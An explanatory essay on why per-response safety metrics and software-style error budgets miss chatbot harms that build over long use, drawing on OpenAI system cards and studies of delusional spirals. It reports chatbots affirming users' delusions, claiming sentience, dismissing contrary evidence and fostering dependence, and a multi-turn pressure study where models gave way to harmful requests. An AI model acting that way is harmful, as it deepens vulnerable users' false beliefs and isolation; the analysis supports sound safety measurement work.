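# Chatbot harms that build up over long use, and why per-response error rates miss them

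## Error rates, error budgets and the harms in question

Some chatbot harms build up over a long conversation, or over weeks of conversations, and no single message from the chatbot would show them. In an invented example, an office worker asks a chatbot whether a colleague's email sounds curt, and the chatbot agrees that it could come across as cold. Two days later she describes three meetings that went ahead without her, and the chatbot helps her arrange them into a timeline. When she says her sister thinks she is reading too much into it, the chatbot remarks that her sister has never worked there. By the second month she talks to the chatbot every evening, has stopped phoning her sister, and believes her department is running a campaign to push her out. A reviewer who picked one of the chatbot's messages at random would find a polite, sympathetic answer to her question and would pass it.

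Companies that run chatbots mostly measure safety as that reviewer does, one message at a time. Engineers keep websites reliable in a similar way. They count failed requests, agree on a limit, and stop or reverse changes when failures exceed it. This method has a good record with websites, but it is much less certain to work for a case like the office worker's. The first reason is what gets counted.

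### Responses, sessions and trajectories

A response is one message from the chatbot, and most safety metrics are based on individual responses. A session is one continuous conversation. A trajectory is the whole sequence of a user's exchanges with the chatbot, whether in one session or hundreds. A user may stay with the same product while the company replaces the model behind it several times. A trajectory-level harm depends on the sequence of exchanges and may be absent from every individual response.

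Three such harms are relevant here. In reinforced delusion, a user brings a false belief or suspicion, the chatbot affirms or elaborates it, and the user returns with a stronger version. A series of such exchanges is a delusional spiral. Emotional dependence is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI calls it emotional reliance and has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of it, according to The Decoder. Gradual persuasion is a slow shift in the user's judgement, or a growing habit of deferring to the chatbot, where no single response argued for the view the user ended up with. Providers have given the three harms unequal attention. When OpenAI described its work on sensitive conversations in October 2025, it listed psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance as the areas of focus, but not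 gradual persuasion.

Sycophancy can contribute to all three. It is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among the main advances of its GPT-5 models. A single flattering response is a minor fault that is easy to mistake for politeness, and its effect depends heavily on how many others came before it.

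Earlier responses also shape later ones directly, because they change the text the model receives, though not the model itself. Within a session, that text includes the earlier messages, so a concession the chatbot made an hour ago is part of the input for its next response. ChatGPT also has two settings that carry information across sessions. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, saved memories are details the user has asked ChatGPT to keep, such as a name or a dietary preference. The chat-history setting lets it draw on past conversations more loosely, so a user who once mentioned liking Thai food may get a Thai suggestion when asking about lunch. ChatGPT could likewise carry forward the office worker's account of her colleagues as settled background. Deleting the conversation would not necessarily remove that account, because OpenAI says a saved memory can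 outlast the chat that produced it.

OpenAI has also begun to use carried-over context for safety. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and consults when a serious concern arises. OpenAI's reasoning is that a request can look harmless alone but worrying next to what the same person wrote last week. So far the work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and the system looks for danger in what the user writes, although much of the danger in the office worker's case came from what the chatbot wrote.

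### How a provider arrives at an error rate

A per-response rate is the share of all responses that a grader marks as harmful or as breaking policy. To estimate it, a provider has a grader check a sample of responses against a written policy, then reports the share that pass or fail. The grader is nearly always another language model, because people could not read enough responses.

OpenAI has for some time called its version of the metric "not_unsafe", and reports it in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a grading model checks that a response contains nothing that the relevant policy disallows, and the score is the proportion of responses that pass. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objects to OpenAI's mental health tests because they check whether the model violated the policy, while he cares most about whether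 the response helped or harmed the user.

The choice of sample matters as much as the grader. For one set of tests, OpenAI picks hard cases built around situations that its existing models handled badly. On these, the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.273 for mental health, a category that covers signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and 0.507 for emotional reliance. The version that replaced it in October scored 0.926 and 0.976. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the 0.273 does not mean that nearly three quarters of such conversations went wrong in ordinary use. The same model's scores can also vary between reports. About two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave the August version 0.251 and 0.688 in the same two categories. The model had not changed, so the rise from 0.507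 to 0.688 must be due to the test set, the grader or chance.

The other kind of sample tries to match real use, and it comes closest to giving a strict per-response rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how, before release, the company took users' conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and removed identifying details. It then replaced the last response in each with a new one from GPT-5.5 and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would be marked as potentially violating its harassment policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) similarly estimates that 99.9534% of that model's outputs would not violate the policy. Both estimates leave out OpenAI's other safeguards, so the company expects lower violation rates in practice. It also calls the method experimental and sometimes significantly biased,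 because regenerated responses do not reproduce the rates seen in live traffic even when the model is the same. For slow harms, it matters particularly that the new model writes only the last response in each conversation, while its predecessor wrote all the earlier ones.

OpenAI runs tests in which the model being tested holds a whole conversation with a simulated user, and the grader reads every message from the model instead of only the last. The result is still a share of messages, including in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), by which time the company had renamed its main metric "safe completion rate".

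OpenAI also measured how often GPT-5.1 gave undesired responses in sensitive situations during live A/B tests, in which different groups of users receive different versions. Such responses were so rare, and the groups so small, that the estimates had wide error bars. For emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant looked slightly worse than the October version in both the prepared tests and live use, though the live result had low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate further and update its safeguards where needed. The system card gives no threshold at which OpenAI would have held the model back or withdrawn it.

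### Error budgets in software

Engineers who run large online services have a standard way of deciding how much failure to accept. Site reliability engineering, a discipline developed at Google, manages a service's reliability through measurement and agreed rules. It starts from a service level objective (SLO), which Google's *Implementing SLOs* describes as a target level for a service's reliability. The target is always below 100%. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that the last increments of reliability cost a great deal and bring users almost nothing, since someone on a phone that works 99% of the time cannot tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% reliable one.

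Whatever the target leaves over is the error budget, the amount of failure that a service allows itself in a period before a fixed response follows:

error budget = (1 − target) × number of requests

A service that handles 2.5 million requests in a day with a target of 99.99% can fail 250 of them and still meet the target. This allowance is its error budget. At Google, product managers set the target for each quarter, and a neutral monitoring system measures the service's actual performance. Developers can keep releasing new versions while some of the budget remains. Once failures have used it up, releases stop until the service is more reliable. A less strict version of the policy slows releases or rolls them back as the budget runs low. The policy resolves a recurring conflict between developers, who are rewarded for speed, and reliability engineers, who are rewarded for stability. Google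 says it works only if the engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

Teams write down beforehand what they will do if a service exceeds its error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a model document for an online game. If the service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts every change except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. If one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must hold a formal review and commit to at least one top-priority fix for the root cause. Disputes over the arithmetic go to the chief technology officer. The policy restricts new releases because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages.

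When an error budget covers a month, engineers also watch the burn rate to catch problems before the month ends. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines this as how fast a service uses up its budget relative to the objective. At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly when the period ends, and at 10 it runs out in a tenth of that time.

Suppose that a chatbot provider adopts the scheme. It wants 99.99% of responses to pass its grader over 30 days, and in that time its chatbot sends one billion responses. The error budget is 0.0001 × 1,000,000,000, or 100,000 failing responses. If traffic is even, the chatbot sends about 33 million responses a day, and the budget lasts as follows:

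| Burn rate | Share of responses failing | Failing responses per day | Time until the budget is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | about 3,300 | 30 days |
| 2 | 0.02% | about 6,700 | 15 days |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 33,000 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 10% | about 3.3 million | 43 minutes |

Google suggests alerting an engineer immediately when a service uses 2% of its error budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket for the next working day when it uses 10% in three days. For this chatbot, the one-hour alert would go off after 2,000 failures in about 1.4 million responses. Four nines (99.99%) would be a demanding target for a language model's behaviour. The harassment estimate for GPT-5.5, 0.056%, would by itself mean a burn rate of 5.6 and use up the budget in a little over five days, although that estimate is for the model without its surrounding safeguards.

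### What the transfer to model behaviour assumes

Some proposals already apply error budgets to AI systems. *The CASE Framework* (2026) applies the formula above to AI agents that act on a company's behalf, counting decisions instead of requests. Invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns use up the budget, and as it shrinks, the company hands more of the agents' work back to human reviewers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sets a "failure budget" per 1,000 requests that varies with the use and weights failures by seriousness. It allows customer-facing chatbots at most 5 per 1,000, fifty times what a 99.99% target would permit. Both schemes count individual decisions or requests.

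An error budget works for chatbot harms only if engineers can count the failures, see them quickly, and stop them by restoring the old version. Later sections compare each of these assumptions with the evidence on delusion, dependence and persuasion.

Errors are easy to count when a server either returns a page or does not. For a chatbot, a grader must judge each response against a policy, and in a case like the office worker's, the grader may find none that fails. Error counts can mislead even in ordinary software. In Google's example of an address-book application, a profile picture that fails to load and a private contact list shown to a stranger each count as one error, but the second could justify shutting down the whole service.

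Software engineers have their greatest advantage in how quickly they can detect a failure. On a service with a 99.9% target, one of Google's simplest alerts detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, and the slowest alert Google recommends looks back over three days. The corresponding figure for a chatbot is the detection lag, which is the time between users' first exposure to a harmful version and the decision to act on it. This lag can hardly be shorter than the time the harm takes to develop, which was two months for the office worker.

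The remedy also comes from software: a rollback threshold is a value, fixed in advance, at which a provider withdraws a model version and restores an earlier one. OpenAI had no such threshold when it rolled back an update that had made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic in April 2025. Rolling back a website usually fixes the problem, and the visitor has lost only a few minutes. A rollback of ChatGPT would give the office worker a different model, but her saved memories would remain and her sister would still be waiting for a call.

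## Why a per-response rate cannot register accumulating harm

An error budget takes its count of failures from a per-response rate, but in the office worker's case that count may well be zero. A better grader would solve only part of the problem, because the rest comes from averaging the grades.

### What the average leaves out

Let M be the number of responses a chatbot sends in a month, and let the grader give each one a score g, which is 1 if the response fails and 0 if it passes. Then:

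per-response rate = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

The harm to a single user has a different form. If x stands for her messages and y for the chatbot's responses, then:

harm to one user = F(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₙ, yₙ)

Total harm, F, is a function of the whole trajectory, in order. For some harms, F is a count of bad responses. If every insult hurts its reader equally, for example, total harm is proportional to the number of insults, and the rate measures it well. In a delusional spiral, F may also depend on who received which responses, in what order, and what that person wrote in between, none of which is included in the formula for the rate.

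If all the responses were redistributed among users at random, each keeping its original score, the rate would stay exactly the same because neither the total score nor M would change. But the office worker would now have a recipe, some tax advice and one sympathetic remark about an email, and the rest of her responses would have gone to strangers who would forget them. The accumulated harm to her would be gone, yet a provider that watches only the rate could not tell the two situations apart.

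### Messages and people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment, the estimates were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. The share of users is seven times the share of messages for the first and five times for the second, although both shares describe the same traffic.

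The percentage of messages is lower than the percentage of users because a person in difficulty also sends ordinary messages, about recipes or spreadsheets, which enlarge the denominator of the message figure. The user figure counts her once however much she writes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts weekly traffic in July 2025 at 18 billion messages from 700 million users, or about 26 each. At that volume, OpenAI's percentages for psychosis or mania come to about 490,000 people and 1.8 million messages, or 3.7 messages per person. For attachment they come to about 1.05 million people and 5.4 million messages, or 5.1 per person. These ratios are rough because the traffic figures are three months older than the percentages, and the percentages are rounded. A rounded 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, which alone puts the 3.7 anywhere between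 about two and six.

OpenAI's figures for suicide cannot be divided in the same way because they cover different signs. It reported that 0.15% of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained either those signs or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

All of these figures describe signs of distress or attachment in conversations. They do not show that ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's condition, since many people would already have had the problem. They also do not show how ChatGPT responded. OpenAI reported separately that undesired responses fell by 65% in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not say how many of the 0.07% had received an undesired response, or how many had received one repeatedly. Even if both improvements are real, they do not show whether fewer people were coming to harm.

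A weekly share is also a poor measure of change, because it measures prevalence (the share of users who show a sign in a period) rather than incidence (the rate at which new users begin to show it). A steady 0.07% could be the same half a million people every week or a different half million each time. The categories overlap too, so adding their shares would count some people twice.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are hard to detect because they are rare. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If such a test were right 99.9% of the time, then among a million people it would find nearly all of the 100 who are ill but also flag about 1,000 who are healthy.

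Confusion over denominators can also make unlike figures seem to agree. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of patient records at a single US site, estimates a prevalence of 0.013% among patients with a psychosis diagnosis and presents this as converging with OpenAI's estimates. But OpenAI's 0.01% is a share of messages, while the study counted patients, so the closeness of the two figures is weak evidence that they measure the same thing.

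### The same failures, different people

A rate also doesn't measure how failures are distributed among users. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users who each receive 100 responses in a month, and the grader flags 0.01% of those billion responses. The 100,000 flagged responses could go to 100,000 people once each, or to 1,000 people 100 times each.

| | 100,000 people, once each | 1,000 people, 100 times each |
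|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Per-response rate | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Users with at least one flagged response | 1% | 0.01% |
| Users with ten or more | none | 0.01% |

If the flagged responses affirm false beliefs, the right-hand column is far more worrying, because most people can dismiss one bad answer, but those 1,000 users received only flagged responses all month. The share of users with at least one flagged response is a hundred times lower in that column, so a provider that counted only the users affected would conclude that the safer case was the more dangerous one. The provider also has to count how many flagged responses each user received.

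Chatbot use is uneven enough for this to matter. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, while fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (2024) reports that 18 of 214 students wrote more than half of all the messages. Heavy use and harm may also go together. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the participants who used ChatGPT longest became more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less.

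Google's engineers had the same problem measuring the reliability of its office applications. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the limits of the success ratio, the share of requests that a service completes. In one large group of users, 1% of people generated 62% of all events, so the ratio mostly reflected that 1%. It also could not distinguish ten seconds of trouble every hour from six hours of trouble once a quarter. The engineers replaced it with a measure that adds up each user's minutes of working and failing service, then finds the worst period of each length, from one minute upwards. Introducing the measure across the applications took about a year, mostly spent deciding which operations to count.

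A per-response rate also gives heavy users extra weight, because more of the sampled responses are theirs. This does little to reveal accumulating harm, even if heavy users are the ones at risk, because the sampled responses aren't linked to one another. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations for their study of what people use ChatGPT for, and took one message from each. This is a sensible way to survey topics, but a safety team that sampled the same way could never see a failure repeat within a conversation.

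Harm concentrated in a few users can also raise the rate too little to detect, even when the grader catches some of it. Suppose a new model version draws another 1,000 of the 10 million users into delusional spirals, and the grader flags five of each person's 100 responses. The rate rises from 0.01% to 0.0105%. A sample of a million responses would then contain an average of 105 failures instead of 100, but chance alone typically moves the count by about ten in either direction.

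### Failures late in a conversation

Models can behave worse late in a conversation than at the start. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured this with three fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model received two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a separate model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every response safe or unsafe.

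The researchers define depth as a message's position in the conversation, counting both sides, so depth 11 is the chatbot's sixth response and depth 101 its fifty-first. Up to depth 11, they had each side write two alternative messages at every step and followed all 2,048 resulting paths, repeating the exercise with ten random seeds. Beyond that the number of paths becomes unmanageable, so they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request and ran them to depth 101. The share of safe responses fell in every case:

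| Model | Request | First response | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Over the long conversations, Llama Guard rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe but fewer of the model's responses as safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions make further concessions more likely. This explanation is tentative because a mildly worded message can still pursue a harmful aim, and their experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of accumulated content.

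These results are not a forecast for ChatGPT. The models are small, there were only two requests, and the verdicts come from a single classifier that the researchers did not check against human reviewers. The simulated user was also a determined adversary, whereas the office worker wanted sympathy. Other evidence is more encouraging. *ADVERSA* (2026), a small study of frontier models under sustained pressure, found that the models did not gradually give way. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed its policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

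The difficulty for the rate remains wherever some decline exists. A grader can recognise an unsafe fifty-first response perfectly well, but few conversations last that long, so such responses barely affect the average. Suppose one response in 1,000 comes after the fiftieth in its session, and these late responses fail 1% of the time while all others fail 0.01% of the time:

0.999 × 0.01% + 0.001 × 1% ≈ 0.011%

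Late responses are a hundred times more likely to fail than early ones, yet they raise the overall rate by only a tenth. If their failure rate doubled to 2%, the overall rate would rise from 0.011% to 0.012%. A provider can fix this particular problem by reporting the rate separately for each conversation depth.

### Harm when every response passes

The office worker's example is harder because there may be no failing response at any point in the conversation. In one message, the chatbot arranges the meetings she missed into a timeline, which is ordinary help that someone whose colleagues really were excluding her would need. In another, it remarks, correctly, that her sister has never worked there. Together, the messages give her a case against her colleagues and a reason to dismiss her sister, who doubted it.

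Suppose a chatbot sends two messages, A and B, that are harmless alone but harmful together. If F measures harm, then F(A) = 0, F(B) = 0 and F(A, B) = 1. A grader who scores each message by the harm it does alone gives both a 0, so the total is 0 when the actual harm is 1. Using a finer scale than pass and fail does not help, because both scores are still 0. Any method that scores each message in isolation and adds up the results will miss harm that comes from the combination.

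This part of the argument comes from *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which builds on work by Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery on the ethics of interaction. The paper uses the term "interaction harms" for gradual changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that develop through repeated exchanges. Its example is a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each response passes standard safety tests, but the system slowly shapes the student's decisions and emotional dependence.

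Ibrahim and colleagues make three criticisms of existing tests. Most evaluate single responses to fixed prompts. They are designed for a universal user, although people differ in what they bring to a conversation and models adapt to them. They also measure what a model writes, but the harm lies in its effect on the reader. For example, a grader can establish that a response contains manipulative language without knowing whether it changed anyone's decision.

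The student is hypothetical, but clinicians have described similar patterns. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that a minority of users appear to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It also lists harms that can arise even when no message is overtly unsafe, including lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people. These are clinical observations, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how often.

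### Compounding the rate

An engineer might accept all this and try to work out each user's risk from the rate. If every response has a probability p of failing, a user who receives n responses has this probability of meeting at least one failure:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.01% and n at 100, the formula gives 0.995%, or 99,500 of the 10 million users in the earlier example. That estimate is almost exactly right if 100,000 people experience one failure each, but about a hundred times too high if 1,000 people experience a hundred failures each.

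The formula assumes that failures are independent, so that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. Conversations do not work like that, because earlier responses shape later ones. A correct version needs a separate probability for every step:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here pₜ is the probability that response t fails given that no earlier one has. A provider that knows only the average rate cannot calculate these probabilities.

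The rate still limits how many people can be affected. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety across many turns of conversation, uses the union bound, a standard result in probability. Under this bound, the probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities at each step, whether or not failures are independent. Here that sum is 100 × 0.01%, or 1%, so at most 100,000 people are affected. At least 1,000 people must be affected, because nobody in the example can receive more than 100 failing responses. The same rate of 0.01% is therefore compatible with any number of people between these limits.

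OpenAI's figure of 99% for long conversations about self-harm also doesn't show how many conversations contain a failure. If each response had an independent 1% chance of failing, about 40% of conversations with 50 responses would contain at least one failure. But the figure would be the same if every response failed in one conversation out of a hundred and none failed in the rest.

Even when calculated exactly, the formula gives the chance of receiving at least one failing response, not the chance of being harmed. Many people will receive a failing response without coming to harm. For the office worker, every pₜ could be zero, and the formula would then give a risk of zero even if her long use harmed her.

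### A grader that reads the whole conversation

The strongest objection is that this argument assumes a poor grader. Language models can read long transcripts, so a provider could show the grader everything that came before and ask whether the latest response makes matters worse. Some classifiers already read part of the preceding conversation, including those Chatterji and colleagues used to sort messages by topic.

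Mathematically the objection is sound as far as combinations of messages are concerned. Let the grader score each response by how much it adds to the harm, given the whole trajectory so far:

score of response t = F(trajectory up to t) − F(trajectory up to t − 1)

When these scores are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the harm of the complete trajectory. Message B could then score 1 because A came before it. A per-response score can therefore represent any trajectory-level harm if the grader reads the entire trajectory and knows F.

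Some evidence suggests that context matters less than the argument so far implies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) compares two ways of grading the same conversations. One used a model to score each chatbot reply with only the user's preceding message for context, and the other rated the complete conversation. The average of the reply scores closely tracked the full-conversation scores, which suggests that a chatbot that handles a conversation badly usually also writes individual replies that look bad. But close overall agreement can hide a few conversations where the two methods diverge, and this section is about those conversations. The paper also notes that its reply scores cannot show how earlier context changes the meaning of a reply.

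Even if every score is correct, averaging the scores removes information about how failures are distributed across people. In the card experiment, the grader could read every conversation in full before writing the scores on the backs of the cards, and shuffling the cards would still leave the rate unchanged. The rate would still be a share of responses, and it would not show whether 1,000 people or 100,000 were affected. The grader may judge late responses more accurately after reading the full conversation, but those responses remain a small part of the total. If the provider reports the share of failing sessions instead, a three-hour conversation counts the same as a question about the weather.

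In practice, the repair also covers only one session at a time. The office worker talked to the chatbot nearly every evening for two months. If those sixty or so conversations were graded separately, each would show a tired woman complaining about work. Only the whole series would show that her suspicions had hardened, and even that might not show that she had stopped phoning her sister, because a transcript contains only what the user chooses to mention.

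A provider could go further by giving the grader each user's entire history and counting how many people were affected and how badly. In principle this deals with all four problems, but it replaces the per-response rate with a user-level indicator, which is measured per person over a period. It also requires much more reading. To score every response in a 50-exchange conversation against everything before it, the grader has to read 1,275 exchanges instead of 50, and that number grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

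The provider would also have to tell the grader what to look for. This is contentious even for single responses, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues propose experiments with people to establish which patterns in a chatbot's behaviour change what users believe or do. They argue that once researchers have confirmed such a link, they can check for the pattern with an inexpensive static test. A per-response rate could then serve as an early warning of a harm that researchers had already measured in people.

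## How delusional beliefs are reinforced over a conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend experiments on people, but an experiment on delusions would be unethical because it would mean trying to make someone delusional. Researchers have instead studied the conversations of people who became delusional while using a chatbot.

### What the logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed the logs of 19 such people, which held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some participants answered a public call, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel a chatbot has harmed them. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the logs recorded the model, it was usually GPT-4o, whose sycophantic update OpenAI rolled back in April 2025.

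Several of the 19 participants began with an ordinary subject. One asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another, who had come to think the chatbot was sentient, showed it articles and comments from acquaintances that contradicted this belief. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

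The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, with the three preceding messages as context. A code counted as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes. The table shows how often chatbots did some of these things, averaged across participants so that the heaviest users do not dominate.

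| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages |
|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user's views | 65.0% |
| Raised metaphysical themes, such as its own awakening | 41.7% |
| Attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% |
| Misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% |
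| Dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs | 2.7% |

Some of these figures are probably too high. The researchers checked 560 of Gemini's labels and confirmed only 183 of the 299 that marked a behaviour as present. Among the other 261, Gemini had missed a behaviour in just eight. They confirmed 13 of 14 labels for claims of sentience, but only 4 of 13 for grand significance. The study also has no comparison group, and chatbots may affirm contented users nearly as often. Moore and colleagues warn that their codes do not identify delusional conversations.

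The 59,822 responses that endorsed a delusion stand out in the logs of 19 people, but they would barely raise a provider's per-response error rate. Even if ChatGPT had sent all of them in a single week of July 2025, they would have amounted to about one for every 300,000 messages it received that week.

Moore and colleagues also examined which messages were associated with longer conversations. For each code, they compared how many messages followed a message with that code and one without it, at the same relative point in the conversation. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may prompt such messages. The second explanation must account for some of the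 effect, because chatbots were 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in the three messages after the user had done so.

### Four pathways of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the order of messages to examine whether the user or the chatbot was leading, which the frequencies do not show. The study used almost the same logs and kept one label for each message: whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning it expressed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes and fiction did not count. By this definition, 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion.

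Their statistical model has four pathways. A chatbot's delusional messages can make the user's later messages more likely to be delusional (belief reinforcement), and the user's delusional messages can do the same to the chatbot's (belief mirroring). Each side's messages can also affect its own later ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment in the user and self-consistency maintenance in the chatbot.

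For each pathway, the model keeps a running total, z, of the influence from earlier messages:

zₜ = e^(−λ) × (zₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

Here u is the number of new delusional messages on that pathway since the previous turn, and λ determines how fast their influence fades. A turn is one message from the side whose behaviour the model is predicting. Each delusional message raises the total, and this increase decays exponentially. If another delusional message arrives before the increase has faded, its effect adds to what remains. All the totals reset to zero when a new conversation starts.

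The model then converts the totals into a prediction about the next message:

log-odds that the user's message is delusional = α₁ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

log-odds that the chatbot's message is delusional = α₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The α terms are baselines. For a typical participant they are −2.98 for the user and −2.57 for the chatbot, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 7%. Each β sets the strength of a pathway. The researchers let the baselines and strengths vary between participants and estimated these typical values:

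| Pathway | Strength (β) | Decay per turn (λ) | Half-life in turns | Average influence in the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 2. User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| 3. User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 4. Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's message has a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while a chatbot's message has a weaker effect on the user that lasts longer. The two are equal when:

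5.68 × e^(−1.51t) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86t)

t = ln(5.68 ÷ 1.25) ÷ (1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3 turns

In whole turns, the chatbot's influence on the user is the larger from the third turn onwards:

| Turns after the message | User's influence on the chatbot | Chatbot's influence on the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The values in the first row are already well below the starting strengths because the model applies one turn of decay before a message has any effect. A single delusional message from the user still raises the probability that the chatbot's next response is delusional from about 7% to 21%. By the third turn, the chatbot's influence on the user is larger than the user's influence on the chatbot, but a delusional chatbot message raises the odds of a delusional user message by only about 10%. The effect of a single message fades quickly in both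 directions, so a long spiral requires either constant repetition or a pathway that fades more slowly.

### Why the chatbot's own messages matter most

The chatbot's influence on itself fades slowly. The total effect of one delusional message over all later turns is β ÷ (e^λ − 1), which is about 4.0 for the chatbot's influence on itself, 3.0 for the user's influence on themselves, 1.6 from user to chatbot and 0.9 from chatbot to user. The chatbots also wrote more than twice as many delusional messages as the users did, so they influenced themselves more often as well as for longer. Together, these differences explain why the chatbot's self-influence averages 1.09 while no other pathway averages more than 0.39.

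If a typical chatbot has endorsed a delusion in each of its last five messages and the user has endorsed none, the probability that its next message will be delusional is about 60%, compared with a baseline of 7%. In the actual logs, the chatbot's own earlier messages had multiplied the odds of a delusional message at least sevenfold for about a quarter of its responses. The same was true of only 2.8% of users' messages.

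A plausible reason is that the chatbot's input includes its own earlier messages, and a response consistent with them will continue a mistaken theory as readily as a sound one. Developers generally want this consistency because a chatbot that often contradicted itself would be of little use. But when a user begins to doubt the theory, the chatbot may keep supporting it because its earlier messages did. Mehta and colleagues conclude that safety tests should check whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful response, as well as whether it avoids the first one.

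The estimates for this pathway may be too high. The labelling model read the three preceding messages as context, so a run of delusional messages could have made it more likely to label the next one delusional. A conversation that stays on one delusional subject would also look like self-influence. The labels were wrong for about a quarter of the chatbot messages marked as delusional and a third of the user messages. Because the totals reset with each new conversation, the estimates don't cover the effects of saved memories, or someone like the office worker who returns every evening with the same suspicion.

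### How a careful reasoner can be misled

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether only careless or gullible people could be drawn into such a spiral. It simulated a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

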